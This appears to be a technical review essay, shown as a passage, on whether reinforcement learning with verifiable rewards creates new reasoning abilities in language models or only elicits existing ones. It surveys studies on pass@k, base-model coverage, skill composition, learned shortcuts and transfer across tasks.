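The small model with 48 gains and 175 losses came from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which argued that long enough reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had trained on one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Their recipe, as Wu and colleagues describe it, adds several changes to GRPO that keep the model's attempts varied over a long run. They kept the penalty for drifting from a reference model but periodically reset that model. In Li and Liu's formula, each reset restarts the multiplication from the probabilities already reached, so a long run can raise a rare answer's probability much further than a single round could.

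*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with *ProRL*, retested a ProRL model and partly supports *ProRL*'s findings. The model kept its lead over the starting model on three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, up to the largest number of attempts shown. On another version of graph colouring, it solved 96% of puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. Longer training seems to have brought some new problems within reach but put a larger number out of reach. The test reveals little about pretraining, though, because the starting model was already a distilled version of R1.

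In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. The copy saved after only 4 billion tokens scored about 2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem. GRPO raised that score to about 18%. Some runs that started from very early copies failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

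When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the saved copies, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they first fine-tuned a copy on one worked solution per problem, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the drop in pass@32 comes from the usual order of training, in which fine-tuning precedes reinforcement learning, and not from reinforcement learning itself.

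Going straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had done the same and still ended up solving a narrower range of problems. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts per problem, and in many of the earlier study's comparisons the base model overtook the trained model only after more attempts than that.

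Their other results fit rather well with the view that reinforcement learning elicits existing abilities. Saved copies of the model that did better at pass@k before reinforcement learning also did better after it. Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Making the model four times larger hardly increased the improvement from reinforcement learning, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased it a lot.

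### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish a solution from a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. At that rate, 1,024 guesses include at least one right answer about 64% of the time, as the table of success rates shows.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by DAPO, using a smaller DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept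 a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked some solutions by hand. For the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve, they found at least one sound solution from the base model on 24 of 25 problems, and from the trained model on 23 of 25. For hard AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are tiny, and the AIME check used a much smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues tested.

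The verdict also depends on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of a correct response. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The final answer is right because the two mistakes cancel. One reader might reasonably credit the method, while a stricter one would reject the solution. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that their judge sometimes gives conflicting verdicts on the same solution, so they had it check every solution several times to reduce the errors.

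The earlier version also explains how rewarding right answers can improve reasoning that no program checks. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of attempts and gets 90% of those right, and reasons badly in the other 90% and gets 10% of those right by luck. Half of all the right answers then come from bad reasoning, and GRPO rewards them as much as the right answers that come from sound reasoning. But the average advantage, by the formula in the previous section, is about +1.87 for sound attempts and −0.21 for unsound ones, so sound reasoning becomes more common. The proof, which requires each group to contain both successes and failures, shows how reinforcement learning can make sound reasoning more reliable. It leaves open whether reinforcement learning can produce sound reasoning in a model that never had any.

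Programming gives better evidence because guesswork almost never produces code that passes every test, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues tested two other trained models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and found gains that lasted up to 1,024 attempts. In *The Invisible Leash*, one of those models, Skywork-OR1, gained 24 questions and lost 52 on a mixture of puzzles, factual questions, science and code. Training may well make a model able to solve more problems of the kind it practised, but unable to solve some others.

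Many benchmarks also leave little room for gains. The base model in the table of algorithms solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so a trained model could gain at most 3.8 percentage points but could lose far more. Wen and colleagues found that Skywork-OR1 differed from its starting model at large *k* only on medium and hard programming problems. A fair test of whether training creates new abilities needs many problems that the base model fails even after a large number of attempts.

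### Is one success in a thousand an ability?

Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to look for the limits of a model, not to measure its practical usefulness. Usefulness depends largely on whether the user can identify a correct attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run 1,024 attempts and keep one that passes, though this would take up to 16.8 million tokens per problem at the maximum length Yue and colleagues allowed for mathematics. Someone who wants a medical diagnosis would have no way to tell which of 1,024 answers was right. For that person, training that takes a model from being right once in a thousand attempts to nine times in ten has added an ability.

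Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. The starting model solved the graph-colouring puzzles 12% of the time, and the ProRL model solved them 96% of the time. If a longer job consisted of ten independent steps with those success rates and no retries, the starting model would finish it about once in 1.6 billion attempts, and the trained model about 66% of the time. By Li and Liu's definition, training would have created the ability to do the whole job, even though it only elicited the ability to do each step. Real jobs don't divide so neatly, and a model also has to know which step comes next. But evidence that RLVR only elicits short skills doesn't show that it can't create longer ones.

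The narrowing also hinders further training, even if nobody would ever use the thousandth attempt. Reinforcement learning depends on rare successes, and the narrowed model has stopped producing some of them.

### What small open models can show about frontier systems

Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies stop at 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. The companies with the most capable systems rarely release the base models, so outsiders can't sample them a thousand times and compare them with the trained versions. Even with open models such as Qwen, outsiders don't know what was in the pretraining data, so a base model that solves an old problem on its 500th try may be reproducing a solution from that data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, therefore used synthetic tasks, which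 let them control everything the model had learned.

It's unclear whether the results from small models hold for larger ones. The 14-billion-parameter models in *The Invisible Leash* lost fewer questions than the smallest ones, so size may reduce the narrowing, although the larger models also had fewer unsolved questions left to gain. Longer training made the narrowing worse in the GRPO run, and by Karpathy's account the companies have been training for much longer. But they may also train on a far wider range of tasks and let the model use tools and respond to feedback over many turns. Yue and colleagues suggest larger-scale training and this kind of interaction as ways past the limits they found, but they didn't test a model trained that way.

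## When can training create a skill the base model lacks?

When a base model almost never solves a problem, pass-or-fail rewards are not enough to teach it how. Developers have to make success more likely in some other way, such as showing the model worked solutions or rewarding partial progress. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on small models and artificial tasks, where it is easier to establish what a model could do before training. In several of these experiments, training created a new skill, usually by combining simpler skills the model already had.

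### Coverage and the base-model barrier

Coverage is the probability a base model gives to successful answers to a task. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trace the idea to theorists who argued in 2025 that coverage predicts the success of later training better than the pretraining loss does. The loss is averaged over tokens, but a small difference per token becomes a large one over a whole answer. Suppose only one 100-token answer is correct. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% produces the answer 37% of the time, while a model that gives each one 90% produces it about once in 38,000 attempts.

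Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyzed how coverage limits reinforcement learning in a simplified model. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and every answer is *N* tokens long, with *k* options for each token. Training adjusts only the last layer of the network. The proof assumes that some setting of that layer scores the correct next token at least γ above every other token whenever the earlier tokens are correct. A checker gives 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 otherwise.

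If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least α, the number of attempts the checker has to grade before the error falls to ε is roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) ÷ γ²

The first term is 100 when α is 1%, and a billion when α is one in a billion. A model that picks each of *N* tokens at random from *k* options has α = 1/*k*^*N*. With 32 options and 128 tokens, the sizes in one of the paper's simulations, α is about 1 in 10¹⁹³, and no computer could make the roughly 10¹⁹³ attempts needed.

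The barrier concerns the error over all prompts, so it depends on the prompts where the base model is weakest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with the likelihood quantile, Q(ε). If a model's chance of answering correctly is 0.1% or less on exactly the worst 5% of prompts, then Q(5%) is about 0.1%. They construct a base model such that, for every training method, there is some set of problems on which getting the error below ε takes at least about 1/(Q(ε)γ²) graded attempts. If the model is only guessing on its worst prompts, that number grows exponentially with answer length. Better pretraining doesn't easily remove the barrier, because in the worst case a model pretrained on too few examples is still guessing on those prompts, while one pretrained on clearly more than enough has already reached the target error without reinforcement learning.

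The result does not rule out using reinforcement learning to make rare solutions reliable, which the same paper proves can be done efficiently. It also applies only to rewards for complete answers. If a checker can confirm after each token that the answer is right so far, the model can try options until one passes and then move on to the next token. The worst case then grows with *N* × *k*, about 4,000 in the example above, instead of *k*^*N*. In a simulation with 32 kinds of prompt, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below one in a trillion on four of them. Rewards for complete answers never improved those four, but token-by-token rewards raised their average.

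Real tasks also usually have many acceptable answers, and real training usually changes more than the last layer, so learning to solve one problem may help with another. A worst-case proof also doesn't establish how often the worst case occurs in practice. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report that Qwen3-8B and its base model both scored zero on the hardest MATH500 problems. This is consistent with the barrier, but they made only 64 attempts per problem, and a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 about half the time.

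### Raising and suppressing the starting probability

Clay and colleagues tested the role of coverage directly. They changed how likely several models were to produce one sentence, the line about life and a box of chocolates from *Forrest Gump*, then used reinforcement learning to try to teach them that sentence. To raise its probability, they fine-tuned each model on film quotes, with this one making up a fifth of the mixture. To lower it, they trained the model away from the sentence. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded only attempts that contained the exact sentence, with a deduction for extra text.

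The table shows the percentage of 10,000 attempts that contained the sentence, before and after reinforcement learning. All the suppressed models stayed at 0%.

| Model | Unmodified | Probability raised first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 42.8 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.52 → 99.9 | 28.75 → 99.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48 → 10.0 | 14.04 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.31 → 0.71 | 7.96 → 92.5 |

Qwen3 8B gives the clearest comparison. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model the new behaviour, but it made the model perfect once fine-tuning had introduced the sentence. The behaviour therefore came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then made it reliable.

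The chance of finding a success to learn from explains much of the rest. Clay and colleagues do not give the group size for these runs, but groups of 16 attempts can serve as an illustration. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 8% of groups would contain at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁶). At 3.5%, about 43% would (1 − 0.965¹⁶).

These results do not establish a threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%, because the two rates come from different models, one about four times the size of the other. Clay and colleagues also describe the Qwen3 1.7B run as a complete failure, although the model's success rate rose from 0.48% to 10.0%. A longer run might have raised it further.

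They then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an attempt into the target:

reward = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

With a reward based on edit distance, an attempt that gets half the sentence right earns more than one that gets none of it, so the model can improve before it first gets the whole sentence right. Qwen3 1.7B reached 48.8% with this reward. But the sentence has 68 characters, and an attempt with one wrong letter still earns about 0.985 out of 1, so correcting the last mistake raises the reward very little. The version of Qwen3 1.7B with the raised probability did worse with this reward than with the pass-or-fail reward.

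An edit-distance reward did not help Qwen3 8B, which still never produced the target sentence. This result is hard to reconcile with Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with almost no probability in the base model. Partial credit helps only if some attempts come closer to the target than others in a way the model can build on, and perhaps none of this model's attempts did.

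Their other test used a 2025 AIME problem about counting the pairs of integers *x* and *y* from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the correct answer is 117, and counting that pair twice gives 118.

For the step-by-step reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each attempt for five steps, from setting up the factors to removing the pair counted twice. The first step earned 0.05 and the last earned 0.25, to discourage the model being trained from completing only the easy steps. All five steps together earned 0.6. The incorrect answer 118 also earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. Attempts lost points for repetition and for leaving out the required answer format.

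The model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, solved the problem in 3.92% of 128 attempts before training. Pass-or-fail rewards raised this to 10.2%, and step-by-step rewards raised it to 92.2%. Qwen2 7B learned the film quote almost perfectly from a slightly lower starting rate, which is another reason to doubt that one threshold applies to all tasks.

Clay and colleagues argue that the trained model combined partial steps into new solutions. But the starting model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts, so by Li and Liu's definition the better reward elicited an existing ability more effectively rather than creating a new one. Clay and colleagues also trained and tested the model on the same single problem, so we can't tell from the result whether it learned a method it could use on other problems.

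The suppressed model, which had been trained to avoid the correct answer, 117, never produced it under either reward, but its average reward rose to about 0.6 with step-by-step rewards. Clay and colleagues conclude that it relearned the intermediate steps. It may have learned to do everything except write 117, or it may have learned only to answer 118, which earned the same reward.

### Combining skills the model already has

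A model can lack a skill even when it has the simpler skills it combines. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they first taught the model individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the composition f(g(x)), in which the output of g becomes the input of f. Their data on Hugging Face indicate that this first stage used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine the functions.

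The model could also combine skills in a second task without reinforcement learning on that task's compositions, provided it already knew the task's individual skills. Yuan and colleagues found neither result when they trained on the same data by next-token prediction. The model seems to have learned something general about combining operations, and it had to practise on its own attempts to do so.

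Other experiments show that this doesn't always happen. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. If supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If it had included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part. Similarly, in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% on separate skills, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that needed two of those skills together. Training on separate skills may therefore be the wrong way to teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends practice on multi-step tasks, because training on combined tasks also improved the individual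 skills.

Qu's own experiment suggests why the results conflict. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and replaces it with the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earns a reward only if every step is correct.

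Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
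| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After training on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning left the two Qwen models at zero but raised Gemma to 47.6%. Qu checked the logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues' model may have had similarly rare successes to build on, while the model in *Select and Improve* had none.

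Gemma's starting success rate was probably far below 0.48%, the rate from which Qwen3 1.7B struggled to learn the film quote. But Qu's problems all use the same two operations, so a success on one can help with the rest. The success rate that training needs to start from therefore depends partly on how much the exercises have in common.

### Discovering shortcuts

Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, whose training data may already have included similar compositions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an invented rewriting system. Its rules replace a string of letters with a single letter. For example, "dff" might become "b", "ae" might become "c", and "bc" might become "a". The researchers pretrained the model on chains of single rewrites, in both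 directions.

In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter. It earned a reward for reaching the target in the right format, even if it broke the rules. Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rewrite at a time. Those required shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a" without writing the intermediate "bc".

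The base model solved none of the 32 test problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. They found that successful attempts increasingly relied on valid shortcuts, which began to spread only after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single rewrites after about 12,500. A shorter run would have missed most of this change, which supports the *ProRL* argument for longer training.

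Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including steps that broke the rules. GRPO also compares successes with failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, in a simplified form, it makes a feature of the attempts more or less likely according to

share of successes with the feature − share of failures with the feature

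Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a faulty shortcut appears in one of the successes and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning, which uses only the successes, would train the model to repeat it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that learning only from successes was enough to protect old skills, but in this experiment the failures helped the model form a new skill.

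The pretraining data also mattered. When it rarely contained several reductions in a row, the model never used shortcuts reliably. The model still did poorly when the researchers raised the total number of reductions to match a more successful run but left them more scattered. It had to see consecutive reductions in pretraining before it could learn to compress them through reinforcement learning.

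A similar test had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, using invented names for the gates so that it couldn't easily rely on what it already knew about logic. As before, the token limit was too low for the model to solve the harder circuits gate by gate. The fine-tuned model rarely solved these within 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, with only 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly hard groups of 40.

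The shortcuts worked with new variable names, so the model had not simply memorised strings. It also correctly applied one shortcut that neither the fine-tuning nor the reinforcement learning had required, in 7 of the 9 circuits where it was useful, though that shortcut closely resembled the ones it had practised. The model never used a different kind of simplification, reducing "(X and Y) or X" to "X", which would have helped in 11 circuits.

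The token limit makes these problems somewhat artificially difficult. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, so with more space it might have solved many of the others one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning created a more compact procedure that made problems solvable within the limit, but the model could have built any new operation from the ones it already knew.

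### Practising just beyond current ability

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the practice problems should be. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on invented word problems, which present a chain of arithmetic operations as a story about, say, animals in zoos. These problems had 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was correct. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20.

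Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems with 2 to 10 operations but did not increase the share it could solve within 128 attempts (pass@128). Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations did raise pass@128, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had not practised. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well. Zhang and colleagues argue that this settles much of the pass@k dispute, because pretraining already covers standard mathematics and programming well, leaving reinforcement learning less to add.

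One recommendation is to train a model on problems it usually fails on the first attempt but can solve given many attempts, and to retest it as it improves. Problems it previously couldn't solve then gradually become suitable for training. This suggests that training can partly overcome the base model's limits, since a model can learn to solve hard problems by first practicing easier ones that use the same operations.

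Reinforcement learning still needs some relevant pretraining examples to build on. In another experiment, half the reinforcement learning problems used a story setting that was rare or absent in pretraining. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed on those problems. At 1%, it worked even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two.

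Splitting a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning gave a result 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning. The mid-training used next-token prediction on problems near the limit of the model's ability, so it gave the model worked solutions that reinforcement learning alone would have had to find by trial and error. The best split could be quite different for a model hundreds of times larger that was pretrained on ordinary text.

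### Matching the remedy to the problem

Qu argues that it makes little sense to ask whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities before asking what the base model can do. The answer depends on whether the model can occasionally produce a complete solution, and whether it can perform the separate skills a solution requires. These two conditions give three cases, each with its own remedy.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate skills | Remedy |
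|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Present | Reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards |
| Composition-limited | Very rare | Present | Examples of combined skills, easier problems first, hints or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | Missing or unreliable | Mid-training, supervised fine-tuning or distillation to teach the missing skills |

In Qu's experiment, the models that knew F and G separately were composition-limited, and a few hundred examples combining the two made reinforcement learning effective. The models that knew only F were acquisition-limited, so they first needed examples of G. Pass-or-fail rewards may still work for composition-limited models if a few attempts succeed, as they did for Gemma.

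To find out which regime applies, developers would first measure pass@k with as many attempts as their compute allows. They would then test each skill separately, giving the model the intermediate result it needs and telling it which operation to perform. Qu uses the lowest success rate among these skills as the measure, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. If a model succeeds at its three required skills 99%, 98% and 60% of the time, the measure is 60%. Developers could also give the model the first few steps of a correct solution. If it can then finish, it probably has trouble planning or linking the steps.

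Sometimes a model solves a task but fails tests of the separate skills the task involves. Qu recommends treating this as an error in the diagnosis until someone has read the solutions, because the model may be using a different method or recalling a memorised answer.

The separate tests can also miss a skill that a model uses in complete solutions. The models that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples used G correctly in some complete solutions, yet they almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. The tests would have classed them as lacking a skill, although reinforcement learning improved them a great deal. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that testing skills separately predicts more than pass@k alone. There is also no principled rule yet for separating the regimes.

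A further difficulty is that a mathematical proof or a software project can be divided into skills in many ways, whereas Qu's artificial problems are known to consist of F and G. The three regimes can help researchers decide what to try first, but nobody has shown that they predict the results of training a large model on real work.

### Where the new information comes from

Better scores do not show that a model has learned anything from its rewards. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on 100 mathematics problems using random rewards, which contained no information about which answers were right, and its scores still rose. The answers the model produced most often received the most rewards by chance, and on mathematics those answers were often correct. The same training lowered the GSM8K score of a different model, OLMo 3, from 86% to about 32%.

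A correct pass-or-fail reward adds information only about attempts the model can already make. The remedies for the harder regimes must add information from another source. In mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, that source is data containing solutions a person or program has already worked out, while in distillation it is a teacher model.

Denser rewards can contain nearly as much of the solution as a worked example. Computing edit distance requires the exact target text. The step-by-step reward for the AIME problem listed the main steps, the correct answer and even the likely wrong answer. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's proof, the checker encodes the right token at every position, so the model can recover the whole answer by querying one token at a time. They leave open how to learn such a checker efficiently. Developers can write these rewards for solved problems, but rewarding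 the right intermediate steps is much harder when nobody knows what they are.

An environment can provide information without containing a solution. For example, a program's tests can show which part of the code fails even if nobody has written a version that passes. In the rewriting experiment, the checker used only the target letter and the required format, yet the model learned shortcuts that no one had demonstrated. It found which combinations worked by trial and error, but it could already do the individual rewrites, and enough of the training problems were easy for it to start succeeding.

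## Do practised skills carry over to tasks nobody trained?

Hardly anyone needs a model that has learned to shorten logic circuits, but AI companies hope that practice on enough different tasks will also make a model good at tasks it never practised. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), calls this the companies' big research bet. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments, each with tools, a starting state and a checker. They expect this to produce general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. A model with those skills would more or less be a general intelligence.

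Patel thinks it is an open empirical question whether RLVR generalises that well. He has doubts partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, remarked that a model may get worse on longer contexts than it trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and Amodei may only have meant that networks handle unusually long inputs badly.

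### Near transfer, far transfer and task coverage

Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it didn't practise. In near transfer, the new tasks belong to the same domain. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta study that trained agents on Sokoban and other environments, gives the example of practising shopping on Amazon and then shopping on eBay. In far transfer, the tools, goals and subject all change, as they do between shopping and mathematics. The Meta researchers say that much of the published evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning concerns near transfer.

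A model can also do well on a wide range of work without any transfer, if developers have trained it on every kind of task its users need. This task coverage is unrelated to a base model's coverage of successful answers. Users might not notice the lack of transfer until they asked for something the developers hadn't thought of. The developers would notice because they would have to keep building environments for each new kind of work. Patel interprets their spending on separate office skills as a sign of this.

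The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adding scenarios within one family of environments, such as more shopping websites, from adding domains with different rules and rewards. Training on "thousands of environments" could therefore support transfer to new scenarios in the same family or to new domains. A model trained on a thousand shopping websites might become excellent at online shopping but little better at anything else.

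### Practice in a simulated company

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, report one of the more encouraging results. Corecraft is a simulated online shop for computer parts, where the model works in customer support. The model has 23 tools for searching and changing more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. In one task, it has to check whether the parts in an order fit together, recommend a replacement and work out the new price.

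Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and another language model judged which ones each answer met. The training reward was the share of criteria met, but the reported results count an answer as a pass only if it met all of them.

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks, once each. Its pass rate on 150 other tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, above Claude Opus 4.5's 33.49%. But they split the tasks at random, so the test used the same shop, tools and records as the training. The results on outside benchmarks are more informative about whether the skills carry over.

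| Benchmark | What it tests | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Making one function call | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL Parallel | Making several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a shop | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is near transfer, since the work in both shops involves looking up orders and applying company policy. Toolathlon is a better test of far transfer because only 11 of its 108 tasks are in its e-commerce category, and the others include managing servers and grading coursework. The trained model solved about seven more tasks per run, and the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

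Mehta and colleagues say the gains were broadest on tasks structured like Corecraft's, such as retrieving data in several steps. However, they give scores by category only for the trained model, so a reader can't see where it improved. They also credit Corecraft's realism and expert-written criteria, but they didn't train a second model in a cruder environment for comparison, which they leave to future work. Practice with almost any set of tools might have helped as much.

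All the researchers work for Surge AI. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, list Surge among the data companies that now sell environments. Surge therefore has a commercial interest in finding that carefully built environments teach broad skills.

### Does practice at mathematics help elsewhere?

Mathematics was one of the first subjects for RLVR because answers are easy to check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most did not carry their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried them over more often than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. But the two groups also differed in data and size, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment.

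Two models were trained from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same set of mathematics problems. One was trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers, and the other on correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table shows average scores on three groups of four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Teacher's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
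| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the middle score for reinforcement learning, but the four results behind it average 51.0.)

Practice at mathematics helped almost as much with other reasoning as with mathematics, but about two thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The version trained on the teacher's solutions scored even higher on that test, at 68.6. A base model has not been trained to answer questions the way a test expects, so a gain that large may partly reflect learning how to answer at all.

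Without ACPBench, the average rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 with the teacher's solutions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics added 15.1 points on hard science questions and 10.9 on programming, but 2.6 on a medical test. The skills do transfer, most strongly to subjects that resemble mathematics.

Huan and colleagues also measure transfer with an index, the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, multiplied by 100. The index can be misleading when a model starts from a low score or learns little mathematics. Another fine-tuned version, trained on solutions without long reasoning, improved at mathematics only from 27.7 to 32.3, yet its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

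The fine-tuned model became much worse at simpler tasks. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0, almost unchanged. Joshi and colleagues showed that better training settings can prevent much of this kind of decline, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than it appears in the table.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern in other studies. Transfer is strong among mathematics, programming and science, and minimal for abstract logic. The survey attributes this to pretraining data, which contains much more of those three subjects than of abstract logic. If so, practising mathematics may make the model more reliable at a kind of careful reasoning it had already learned for those three subjects, and there is less of that reasoning to elicit in others.

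### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used five environments: WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, which requires answering questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; ALFWorld, a set of household chores; and BabyAI, a simple grid world. They trained Qwen2.5 models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores.

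| Practised in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
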